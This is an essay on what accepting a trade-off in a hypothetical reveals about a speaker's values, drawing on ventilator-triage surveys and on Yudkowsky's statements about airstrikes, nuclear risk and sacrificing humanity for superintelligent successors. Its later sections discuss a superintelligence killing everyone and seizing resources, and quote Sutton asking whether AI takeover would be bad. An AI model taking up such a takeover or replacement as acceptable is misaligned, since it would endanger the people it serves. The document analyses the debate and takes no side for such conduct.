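# Whether accepting a trade-off in a hypothetical scenario reveals a speaker's actual values

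## What a hypothetical concession is and what might be inferred from it

A hypothetical concession is a statement that one would accept a bad outcome, or the risk of one, under stated conditions. Suppose someone asks a doctor which of two patients she would let die if both would probably die without a ventilator and she had only one. If she answers "the older one", she has made a concession, and other people can now quote her as a doctor who would let old people die. People dispute such quotations in arguments about torture, medical rationing and, more recently, catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. In the debate over artificial intelligence, readers draw opposite conclusions from what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns of that risk, has said he would accept to avert it.

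Whether such a quotation is fair depends on what an answer given under imposed conditions can show about the speaker. The ventilator case helps answer this because researchers have asked the public about it and some doctors have had to face it.

### The parts of a concession

In *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020), Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues asked 763 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves as intensive-care doctors during the coronavirus pandemic, with one ventilator and two patients. Respondents could treat one patient, treat the other, or toss a coin. They had to assume that an untreated patient would probably die, that both patients wanted treatment, that the forecasts were accurate, and that the patients differed in only one feature, such as age or chance of survival.

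These options and facts are the stipulations, conditions that the speaker takes as given whether or not they are true. The speaker then makes a choice and may add a reservation, such as "but I would want a committee to decide" or "only if no other hospital could take him". Stated in full, the doctor's answer is the conditional sentence "If these were the only options and these were the facts, I would treat the younger patient."

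The reservation is the easiest part of an answer to leave out when repeating it, and leaving it out can lose important information. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 525 UK residents which features of patients doctors should consider when ventilators run short. Ten refused to name any. Five of them thought that picking any feature was unfair or discriminatory, three said they did not know enough, and two gave no reason. A report that recorded only the refusals would not distinguish those who objected on moral grounds from those who said they did not know enough.

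Stipulations ordinarily serve to separate considerations that occur together in life. In the open-ended survey by Chan and colleagues, 81% of participants named age as something that should count, but 64% of their explanations concerned medical matters such as life expectancy and the prospect of recovery, so it is hard to tell whether they cared about age itself or used it as a stand-in for prognosis. Wilkinson and colleagues separated the two by stipulating that the patients had equal survival chances and life expectancy. In three of four pairs, between 71% and 79% of respondents still chose the younger patient. In the fourth, the patients were 72 and 71, and 65% tossed a coin. So youth did count for something on its own, at least for many people.

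Philosophers use stipulation in the same way. The paper *Thought Experiments* adapts Tamar Szabó Gendler's definition of a thought experiment as a judgement about what would be true if an imagined scenario were real. The judgement can be informative even if the scenario is unlikely. However, people do not always accept the stipulated terms. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, participants were more willing to choose a sacrifice in a triage dilemma when the stipulated action was plausible, but plausibility did not significantly affect whether they judged the sacrifice morally right. Some answers to hypothetical questions therefore reflect doubt about the scenario as well as the speaker's values.

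### From a choice to a ranking of outcomes

A listener might infer from the doctor's answer that she considers one patient's death less bad than the other's, that she would actually do what she says, that she supports a policy of doing so, that she believes such shortages exist or are coming, or that she is a certain kind of person. Each inference depends on a premise that is not in her answer.

To rank outcomes is to judge which are better or worse, a subject philosophers call axiology. The listener can infer the doctor's ranking from her choice only by assuming that she chose by comparing outcomes. She may have chosen another way, such as by following her hospital's protocol. When Wilkinson and colleagues asked people to choose between a patient with a 51% chance of survival and one with a 49% chance, about half tossed a coin. They could presumably see which chance was higher, but many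 may have thought the difference too small to justify passing over the other patient.

Even when the premise holds, the ranking shows only which option the speaker prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as comparative evaluations and separates them from judgements that a single thing is good or desirable. So the doctor who prefers one death to another has not called either good.

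What people choose when forced can differ greatly from what they want, as a study of self-driving cars shows. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone, and the results suggested that people want cars to save women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced part of this result. They randomly assigned people to a group with two options or a group with a third option, to treat both sides equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. In the group with the third option, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Unlike the other two options, the third did not mention killing, so a further study reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to kill without regard to personal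 features. Even then, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender.

The two main figures do not contradict each other, because a person who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will give both answers. Her forced answer shows only which of two unwanted options she finds less bad. But people do not always choose equal treatment when it is offered. The ventilator survey offered a coin toss, which also treats patients equally, yet in three of the four comparisons of survival chances large majorities chose the patient with the better prognosis instead. The survey did not offer a second ventilator, which most respondents would presumably have preferred. A physician in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak*, recalling real triage, said, "I felt like a judge who should play God".

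### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what their real choices show. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the method, if a person chooses option X from a set that also contains option Y, she counts X as at least as good as Y.

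That rule can fail when the chooser learns something from the set of options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea over going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. Under the rule, he ranks tea and home as equally good, since he has chosen each while the other was available. A more natural reading is that the new option changed what staying meant. The same can happen with hypothetical questions. A doctor may answer a colleague who asks which of two patients should get a ventilator, but walk out if the colleague adds the option of selling it to the higher bidder.

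Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes it harder to infer preferences from them. Someone who picks a university degree acts on what she expects it to lead to, and an observer who is wrong about her expectations will be wrong about her values. A hypothetical question can avoid this problem by stipulating what she believes. It may also be the only evidence available, because people have preferences between things they will never have to choose between. The encyclopedia entry suggests asking people about these preferences. Their answers can be treated either as behaviour, like other choices, or as reports from people with privileged access to their own minds. The post *conditional revealed preference* argues that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, as well as in her present one. If so, her answers about imaginary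 situations are relevant in principle, provided that they are good predictions of what she would do.

### Side constraints

Inferring a ranking from a choice can also fail because the speaker thinks some acts are forbidden whatever their results. A side constraint is a moral limit that holds even when breaking it would bring about a better outcome. The standard source for the idea is the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes a person A who can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing an innocent fourth, B. On this account, A must not kill B, even though one death may in some sense be less bad than three, because B's right not to be killed limits what A may do and is not a quantity for A to maximise across people.

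The ventilator survey includes a milder example. In some scenarios, respondents decided which of two new patients should get an available ventilator. In others, they decided whether to take a ventilator from a patient already using it and give it to someone with a better chance of survival. Both versions used the same survival chances. In every comparison, somewhat fewer respondents favored the patient with the better prognosis when that meant withdrawing the ventilator from someone else. The act of withdrawal mattered to at least some people, so a listener who inferred from their refusal to withdraw which death they considered worse would be wrong.

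Nozick left open whether constraints hold even in the face of what he called "catastrophic moral horror", which gives critics a line of attack. The Washington Examiner's *The Truth about Torture* argues that anyone who would permit torture to find a ticking bomb has admitted that "Torture is not always impermissible". It likens the only remaining question, when to allow torture, to haggling over a price. Sanchez (2006) uses the same joke to argue that defenders of torture keep returning to the ticking bomb, which looks little like the cases governments face, because accepting torture there makes it easier to defend elsewhere.

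The argument is right that a person who makes an exception for the bomb does not hold an absolute prohibition, and she should stop claiming to. But it follows that she is merely haggling only if there is no position between an absolute prohibition and weighing harms and benefits every time. She might set a constraint aside to prevent a million deaths and still refuse even to start calculating when the number is five. She needs to explain why the threshold is where it is, which is hard, but that difficulty does not show that she has no constraint.

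### From a choice to conduct, policy, belief and character

To predict what the doctor would do on the ward, the listener has to assume that people act as they say they would. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would in hypothetical cases. But *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* compared the answers of 30 obstetricians with records of how they had treated severe bleeding after childbirth, and found substantial agreement. The obstetricians were probably not just remembering what they had done, since only one of the 30 correctly identified which two of the four cases had been their own. Hypothetical answers may predict behavior better when the situation is familiar. The obstetricians had managed such emergencies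 before, whereas most people who choose between two patients on a survey form have never had to make that choice in real life.

A person may also be willing to do something without approving of it. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which participants were often willing to perform an action they had judged morally unacceptable. Endorsing an action means supporting actually doing it. To endorse a policy, the doctor would also have to want others to follow her choice as a rule, in conditions where nobody guarantees the facts, and she might well not want that. According to Chan and colleagues, British Medical Association guidance tells doctors not to ration by age, because age does not itself determine how likely a patient is to benefit. Someone who would save the younger of two otherwise identical patients can consistently support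 that guidance, because real patients differ in other ways.

She may also think that she is the wrong person to decide. Truog, Mitchell and Daley, in *The Toughest Triage*, describe New York guidelines that aim to save the most lives and leave the rationing to an officer or committee with no clinical responsibility for the patient. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 15 of 26 state guidelines recommended separate triage committees, partly to keep decisions objective and partly to spare the treating clinicians distress. A state can therefore agree with the doctor about which outcomes are better and still want someone else to make the decision.

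A hypothetical concession shows what a speaker believes about the world only if she accepted the stipulated facts because she thinks them true or likely. Usually she accepted them because they were part of the question. Governments also plan for conditions they may not expect. Ontario and Alberta both published frameworks for rationing ventilators during the pandemic but, as *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* records, never put them into effect. Writing the frameworks showed that officials thought a shortage possible enough to prepare for, but not that they expected or wanted one. A concession is stronger evidence of a speaker's beliefs when she supplies the conditions unprompted, because people tend to raise scenarios they take seriously.

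Listeners seem to find it most natural to infer a speaker's character. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants rated a person who refused to sacrifice one life for several as more moral than a person who accepted the sacrifice, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, pointed out that earlier studies of such judgements had used a limited set of dilemmas. With a wider set, they found that people who gave deontological answers were not always trusted more than people who gave utilitarian ones. These studies measure what observers conclude about a speaker. The observers are right only if people with the trait give the answer more often than people without it, and this may depend on how the question is worded. Among the 102 students in *High levels of psychopathic traits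 alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, those with stronger psychopathic traits more often gave the answer that maximised lives saved when the question was "Would you…?", but there was no such association when it was "Is it acceptable to…?".

Disputes over hypothetical concessions are mostly about how freely a listener may add premises when interpreting what the speaker said. One view holds that concessions reveal a speaker's priorities, because a forced choice shows what she would give up and for what. A second holds that they commit her only to the conditional sentence, and that the listener adds anything further. This view draws heavily on conversational norms about whether speakers are responsible for what their claims suggest. A third holds that being willing to consider some trade-offs reveals something about the speaker, whichever option she picks, because a decent person would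 have refused the question.

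## Yudkowsky's statements on deaths, nuclear risk and successors to humanity

People arguing about what Yudkowsky would sacrifice to avert a catastrophe from artificial intelligence repeatedly cite three of his statements: one from a 2023 magazine essay, one from a Twitter reply the same year, and one from a later conversation with a podcast host. He was responding to different questions, and the losses he accepted were meant to secure different things. A critic can easily confuse the statements because all three mention terrible losses that he would accept.

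### The TIME essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in TIME that six months was far too short. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, even just in the sense of not killing everyone, could well take thirty years. He argued that people usually learn from failed first attempts, but could not do so in this case because the failure would kill everyone.

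Yudkowsky was proposing a policy, not answering a hypothetical question. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors used to train such models, track every processor sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology, but said he would drop the idea if it complicated matters at all.

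Yudkowsky's controversial sentences are about enforcement. He wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make explicit that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be ready to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if reducing the danger from large training runs required it.

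Yudkowsky was ranking outcomes when he called extinction by AI worse than a full nuclear exchange. He went further and recommended conduct when he told governments to threaten airstrikes and accept some risk of a nuclear response. He never proposed that anyone use nuclear weapons. He also did not say how large "some risk" could be, the figure a government would most need.

The researchers in the ventilator survey told respondents what to assume, whereas Yudkowsky himself asserted the danger as fact, writing, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". His essay is therefore direct evidence of what he believed, as well as of what he would accept given that belief.

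He began explaining his position on force before the essay appeared. In February 2023 he complained of a campaign to fake a story that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, advocate violence. Critics pointed out that governments enforce bans by force. He answered that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. He still wanted police to exist, and he favoured in principle using police or even military force to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens. He would likewise back a treaty against large training runs.

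After the essay, he argued for stating military thresholds openly. If a government would bomb a Russian data centre in dire enough circumstances, he reasoned, everyone is safer when it specifies in advance what would trigger the attack, because the threat is meant to stop anyone from building the data centre. At the TED conference that spring, the host asked him whether anything was justifiable to stop the scenarios he feared. "I don't think that 'anything' works," he replied. He said that the task needed states and international agreements, which ultimately tend to rest on force against signatories and non-signatories alike. He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and he thought the "killer argument" against such violence was that it would fail.

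That last answer, that private violence would not work, is a practical objection, and a listener could not learn from it whether he would also reject violence that did work. One reader also disputed his account of treaties, objecting that countless agreements on trade, climate and disarmament rest on reciprocity and the wish for good relations, without any threat of attack.

The essay spread quickly, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. Online, many of the loudest critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some took his willingness to risk a nuclear exchange as a wish to start one. Defenders answered that he had not called for any nuclear strike. One writer, who shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns about AI but not his confidence, said he would have made the same core request but left out the two most quoted sentences.

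Other readers debated the airstrikes themselves. One objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Another replied that members of the Biological Weapons Convention might also consider force against an outsider that flagrantly broke its terms, after trying diplomacy and sanctions. A third pointed to past airstrikes on facilities in other countries that had not led to war, including Israel's Operation Opera against an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but conceded that the country attacked had no nuclear weapons. This concession is significant because the passage about nuclear exchange matters most when a nuclear power is building the data centre.

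Some of the disagreement depended on how likely people thought doom was. A commenter who put the chance below 20% called the plan insane, but thought it made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put it above 99%. Another thought the proposals might be roughly proportionate even at 10% or 20%. Reactions were milder in one very small test, in which a reader sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the essay overwrought.

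### The answer on Twitter

In response to the essay, someone on Twitter remarked that Yudkowsky had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can.

The questioner asked Yudkowsky for a maximum number of deaths, and he answered by describing a minimum number of survivors. He wrote that enough people had to be left, living near one another, "to form a viable reproductive population", with some margin and a sustainable food supply. As long as that held, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He gave no figure, but a viable breeding population would be a tiny fraction of the eight billion people then alive, so his limit, read literally, allows the deaths of nearly everyone.

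The phrase "allowed to die" in the question could mean that someone may kill these people, that a government may run a policy knowing that they will die, or only that their deaths would be less bad than what AGI would bring. The questioner did not say who would decide or whether the deaths would prevent AGI permanently, and Yudkowsky did not ask for clarification. He answered as though he had been asked at what point the loss becomes irrecoverable, and his reason, the chance of reaching the stars, concerns humanity's distant future. He did not qualify his answer by saying who, if anyone, may kill people or let them die.

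He later deleted the answer. According to a critic who preserved its wording, he did so because he worried that some people would read it as advocating a nuclear first strike. Deleting it for that reason does not amount to retracting it.

The same critic accepted that Yudkowsky had not advocated a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. A defender compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which states prepare to destroy each other rather than let the other side win. The critic replied that deterrence involves committing to a terrible act to make a threat credible, and thought Yudkowsky had simply preferred one terrible outcome to another. Another participant said that a war with survivors is surely preferable to the end of all life on Earth. The critic agreed, provided that AGI was certain to end all life, but objected that Yudkowsky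 had not justified that certainty. By the end they mostly disagreed about his forecast, not about which outcome was worse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has since analysed disputes of this kind as disagreements about conversational norms.

Yudkowsky seemed to treat answering strange hypothetical questions as an obligation. When someone on Twitter complained about people who ask rationalists such questions and then act shocked by the answers, he joked that he was pretty sure that if he ever failed to answer one honestly, "I immediately lose all my magic powers". Critics had also argued for years that people who warn about AI could not really believe everyone would die unless they called for violence, and that they would get someone killed if they convinced others of the danger. Refusing to answer would have fed the suspicion that he was hiding something.

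The sympathetic writer who regretted the two sentences in TIME admired Yudkowsky's openness but thought his policy of answering everything was unwise. He found at least two of Yudkowsky's answers to hypothetical questions wrong and imprudent, even granting Yudkowsky's view of the risk. He said that some questions serve mainly to create material for attacks, and that a person can decline to answer them without being dishonest.

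### The remark to Daniel Faggella

Daniel Faggella is an AI market researcher who hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity. He argues that the great moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His guests can expect questions about whether humans should make way for something better.

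In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all humanity were "the only way, and a reliable way" to bring godlike beings into the world. Yudkowsky described these beings as "superintelligences who still care about each other" and who are aware of the world and having fun.

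Torres published this in July 2025 without naming the other person in the conversation or mentioning that Yudkowsky rejected the premise. In October, Torres used the quotation again in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, attributing it to an exchange with Faggella and adding that Yudkowsky denied this was "the trade-off we are faced with". The October article also distorts Yudkowsky's answer by saying he would "happily" make the trade. His quoted word was "ultimately", which expresses no pleasure and may express reluctance.

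The wording comes only from Torres's quotation. Neither article includes Faggella's question or the surrounding sentences, and both versions of the quotation have an ellipsis in the middle of the key sentence. The likely source is The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with Yudkowsky in Faggella's series on AI governance. The episode page links to the recording but has no transcript. The Trajectory released the episode on 24 January 2025, which fits Torres's placement of the exchange after Yudkowsky's conversation with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram in late 2024. But Torres does not name the episode, so the match is unconfirmed.

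Not knowing what question prompted Yudkowsky's statement matters more here than it would for the TIME essay. Faggella may have asked him to suppose that sacrifice was the only way, or Yudkowsky may have introduced the scenario himself to show how far his values extended. Since he would have chosen the example only in the second case, a listener could draw different conclusions from the same words about what he had on his mind.

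The interview was mainly about human augmentation, which Yudkowsky had also mentioned in a podcast interview about the TIME essay. He said then that researchers would not solve alignment in a few years, and that he hoped a halt would give people time to enhance human intelligence. Readers discussed this idea in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. They debated whether gene editing or whole-brain emulation could arrive before AGI, and whether much cleverer people could design an AI whose motives matched humanity's. Torres brought the trade-off to a different audience, citing it as evidence that Yudkowsky belongs among the "pro-extinctionists" of Silicon Valley.

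### How the statements differ

| | TIME essay | Answer on Twitter | Remark to Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | 2023, after the essay | Probably published January 2025 |
| Prompt | An open letter; no question | How many may die to prevent AGI | Unknown |
| Loss he accepts | Some risk of nuclear war | Any number of deaths that leaves a viable population | All of humanity |
| What the loss secures | Less risk from large training runs | No AGI | Superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life |
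| Does he think the condition holds? | Yes, he thinks the danger is real | He did not say whether mass death would prevent AGI | No |

Unlike the Twitter answer, the essay recommends a plan, so its critics can ask whether airstrikes would deter a country from building a data centre, how likely a nuclear power would be to retaliate, and whether a ban would last long enough to help. The essay also discusses a risk of nuclear war, while the Twitter question was about people who actually die. A person might accept a small risk of losing a billion lives to reduce a larger risk of losing everyone, and still refuse to call the certain loss of a billion lives an acceptable trade.

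In the essay and on Twitter, Yudkowsky accepts danger or death so that some people survive, but in his remark to Faggella he gives up humanity itself. Someone who cared only about the survival of the human species could consistently agree with the essay, and perhaps even with the Twitter answer, while rejecting the trade he described to Faggella. His forecast about AI helps explain the first two statements, but it doesn't explain the remark in the same way. He expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone and leave nothing good behind, whereas in the scenario the successors are guaranteed to be kind, conscious and happy.

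Yudkowsky's Twitter answer and his remark to Faggella both gave great weight to how the long-term future turns out. On Twitter he justified his limit by the chance of reaching the stars, and in the conversation with Faggella he weighed humanity against beings that might reach them in its place.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on minds other than human ones

He had told Wolfram much the same thing. He said that being replaced by a better organism did not trouble him, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better". In another conversation, quoted in Truthdig, he pictured a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He wondered whether people might be sentimental enough to clear everyone off the Earth and keep it as a park. Torres takes this as a plan to eliminate our species. But in the words Torres quotes, Yudkowsky began with "Maybe" and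 did not say what would happen to the people who left. He also saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without upgrades to their brains.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discussed the value of other minds in an online supplement because they did not consider the topic important to the book's core argument. There, they answer the title question of *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* with "We do!" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They write that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, but only after it understands far better how to do so. The institute took the same position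 in a 2024 report, calling it "tragic" never to build such systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares were replying to people who think it might not be bad for AIs to replace humanity. Their examples are Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with both men that minds need not be human to matter, but disagree with them about what a hastily built superintelligence would do.

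They argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of other flourishing minds. Most possible minds do not value variety or the welfare of others, and a superintelligence that lacked these values would probably seize resources and prevent other civilisations from existing in its region of space. A person with broad sympathies therefore has reason to keep power away from such a mind, even though she respects values different from her own. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, which asks whether a tolerant society can tolerate those who would destroy tolerance.

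In a 2023 parable about complexity, Soares challenges the assumption that whatever a clever successor does must be worth something. An engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's goals will at least be complicated. The AI then kills everyone, along with young alien civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxies with intricate puppet shows, no two alike. Nobody is watching the shows, and the AI, which never had feelings, had itself dismantled long ago.

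Yudkowsky and Soares deny that humanity has to choose between its own survival and a good future for other minds, which bears directly on the premise of the remark to Faggella. They argue that backing off from superintelligence for now serves both. If machines kill humanity, they write, its death "won't be a noble sacrifice" on the way to something better. They do not say what they would choose if sacrificing humanity were the only way to secure a good future for other minds and would reliably do so.

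Some of their language is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's answer to that question. They call the destruction of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", but he could consistently say this and still make the trade, since he can accept a loss and still consider it a tragedy. They also say that killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision of the future "sounds like supervillain behavior". If that expresses a side constraint, it seems to forbid the sacrifice he said he would make. He might reply that the constraint no longer applies when everything of value is at stake, or that he was ranking two futures rather than describing an act he would carry out, but he says neither in the words that Torres quotes.

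Torres complains that Yudkowsky and Soares stretch the word "humanity" in their book to cover any posthuman descendants, so that they can oppose human extinction while accepting the end of *Homo sapiens*. The online answer gives this some support. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a future in which humans live alongside strange new civilisations, and they add "or our descendants" in brackets after "humans". They do not say whether those descendants would be the same species as us, or whether anyone who preferred to stay as they are would still have a place.

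## The view that a concession exposes the speaker's priorities

According to Torres, Yudkowsky inadvertently revealed his priorities in his remark to Faggella. This reading assumes that if a hypothetical scenario settles all the relevant facts, people who understand it but answer differently must have different values. Philosophers rely on something like this assumption whenever they build an artificial case, and it gives critics a serious reason to quote concessions.

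### Why stipulations isolate values

People usually argue from facts and values together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters to the conclusion. Suppose a man says he gives nothing to charity because corrupt officials would steal the money. He may be worried about corruption, or he may be using it as an excuse not to give. He can find out which by asking himself whether he would give if he were certain the charity worked.

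In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander recommended this test under the name "least convenient possible world". He had asked friends about a doctor with ten patients, each dying for lack of a different organ, and a healthy traveller with no family whose organs could save them all. One friend objected that the organs would not be compatible. Alexander accepted this and asked what the friend would do if everyone's organs were compatible. The friend mumbled something about counterfactuals and refused to answer. Alexander thought the friend had missed a chance to learn something about morality.

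LessWrong's wiki entry *Least convenient possible world* describes the technique as assuming that every specific detail favours the general argument you are disputing. If such a world is nearly impossible, the entry's advice is to accept that the argument is valid and dispute whether it applies to the real world. Alexander likewise recommended either rejecting the whole basis of the argument or accepting it and naming the fact that stops the argument from applying. He warned against naming the fact and ending the discussion there, because then you never learn whether it was your real reason.

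Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella takes the second form. He accepted the trade but denied that anyone faces it. The denial matters a great deal for predicting what he will recommend, but it does not change which good he said he would give up if he could not have both. Because he thinks the case is unreal, he had nothing to lose by saying that no successors would be worth the sacrifice, but he said that some would be.

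A speaker's answers to several versions of a case reveal more than a single answer does. A reader of Alexander's post suggested changing the features of a case until the answer flips, to find out what the answer depended on. Another reader, discussing the transplant case, proposed that the ten patients draw lots and that the loser's organs go to the other nine. Killing the traveller saves ten people and the lottery saves nine, so someone who would accept the lottery but not kill the traveller cannot be counting only lives. She probably cares about who agreed to the risk.

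Yudkowsky accepted the trade for successors who are kind, conscious and happy, but he and Soares treat the unfeeling AI in Soares's parable as a disaster. So they do not think intelligence alone would justify the loss, unlike people who think that the smartest being deserves to inherit the world.

### Torres's argument

In Truthdig, Torres uses the remark to explain what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they warn of extinction. Torres first distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. If we created posthumans and then died out, our extinction would be terminal but not final.

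If "humanity" includes posthuman descendants, as Torres says it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, only final extinction counts as human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, finds similar definitions elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the far future, count any descendants with at least comparable moral status as "human", even non-biological ones. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone would be part of humanity, so humanity would not be extinct.

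Hypothetical questions are especially useful here because two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction but mean incompatible things by it, and may never notice while discussing how to prevent a disaster they both oppose. Asking them to choose between our species and its successors reveals the difference, much as the ventilator survey separated age from prognosis. In his answer, Yudkowsky used "humanity" for what he would give up, not what he would get, so he was using the word in the narrow sense, whatever he and Soares meant by it in their book.

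Torres supports this reading with other remarks by Yudkowsky, including his comment to Wolfram about being replaced by a better organism. In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical for humans to have human children if they could have transhuman ones, and compared choosing human children to deliberately having a disabled child. He also said that a future of happy "beings of light" had always been the point for people who had long worked on the problem.

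Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction and value our species only as a means of producing its successors. In places Torres goes further, writing that they do not care whether our species goes extinct and that its disappearance is part of the future they want. However, a person can regret losing something without valuing it above everything else, and not caring about something does not imply wanting to destroy it.

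### What the sacrifice shows

Yudkowsky's scenario offers a choice between humans without successors and successors without humans. If he chose by comparing these outcomes, his answer means that he values the successors more than humanity's survival for its own sake. In that case, humanity's survival is not an absolute value for him, one that outranks every other good.

But *h* could still be very large. It would be zero if he were indifferent to humanity's survival and negative if he wanted humanity gone, and he would give the same answer in all three cases. To tell them apart, a listener would have to offer him a third outcome, in which humans and successors both exist. If the two values simply add up, he will prefer that outcome to successors alone if he cares about humanity, have no preference if he is indifferent, and prefer successors alone if he wants humanity gone.

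The phrase "the only way" in Yudkowsky's answer rules out this third outcome. If he added the phrase himself, it is evidence against indifference, because an indifferent person would have no reason to specify that there is no gentler way. The phrase is much weaker evidence if it came from Faggella's question.

The size of the gain also affects what a concession reveals. In the bioethics article, Torres reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people, which is more than 10⁴⁸ for each person now alive. Yudkowsky does not mention this number in the quoted remark, but someone who had anything like it in mind could accept the trade while valuing each living person a trillion times as much as each digital person.

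Torres could reply that, on these numbers, humanity will lose whenever it stands in the way. That worry is reasonable, so it matters how likely such a conflict is. Torres thinks it is almost certain, because the posthumans would regard our species as a waste of resources even if people had built a superintelligence they could control. But this is Torres's forecast, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* that humanity faces such a choice. If they are wrong, they are working towards a future that would destroy our species, but it would not follow that they want to destroy it.

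The passage about children better supports Torres's conclusion. Parents there are free to have either kind of child, and Yudkowsky still leans towards the transhuman one. If all parents made that choice, our species would gain no new members, though existing members who chose eternal youth might live on. This suggests that he gives little weight to continuing the species for its own sake. However, he was raising a question and did not propose stopping people from having human children.

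Yudkowsky's image of Earth as a park probably comes from a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless. The *Transcript* includes the words "so that the earth is still a park after", but a reader warned that it was full of errors. According to another copy of the *Transcript*, he agreed in the same session that a superintelligence would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them, but he thought that making it care even that much was about as hard as making it care completely. Someone who heard only the park remark would not guess that he was discussing how humans might survive.

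### Valuing people and valuing the species

The bioethics article also complicates Torres's own argument. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, with whatever suffering and early deaths it involves, from the later state of being extinct. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the process, while further-loss views hold that the absence of future people, art, science or happiness is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

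Torres holds a qualified equivalence view. On such a view, there would be nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children. So Torres does not value the species for its own sake either, at least not in the sense that its absence would be a loss. It is therefore odd for Torres to treat the lack of this value as proof that Yudkowsky is anti-human. In the Truthdig article, Torres urges readers to value our species "as an end in itself", which fits a further-loss view better. In the bioethics article, Torres does express sympathy for some further-loss views, including one that Torres calls humanism.

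An equivalence view suggests a stronger complaint, which is that sacrificing all of humanity would presumably kill more than eight billion people, most of whom would not have agreed to die. This complaint does not depend on the distinction between terminal and final extinction, or on what Yudkowsky means by "humanity".

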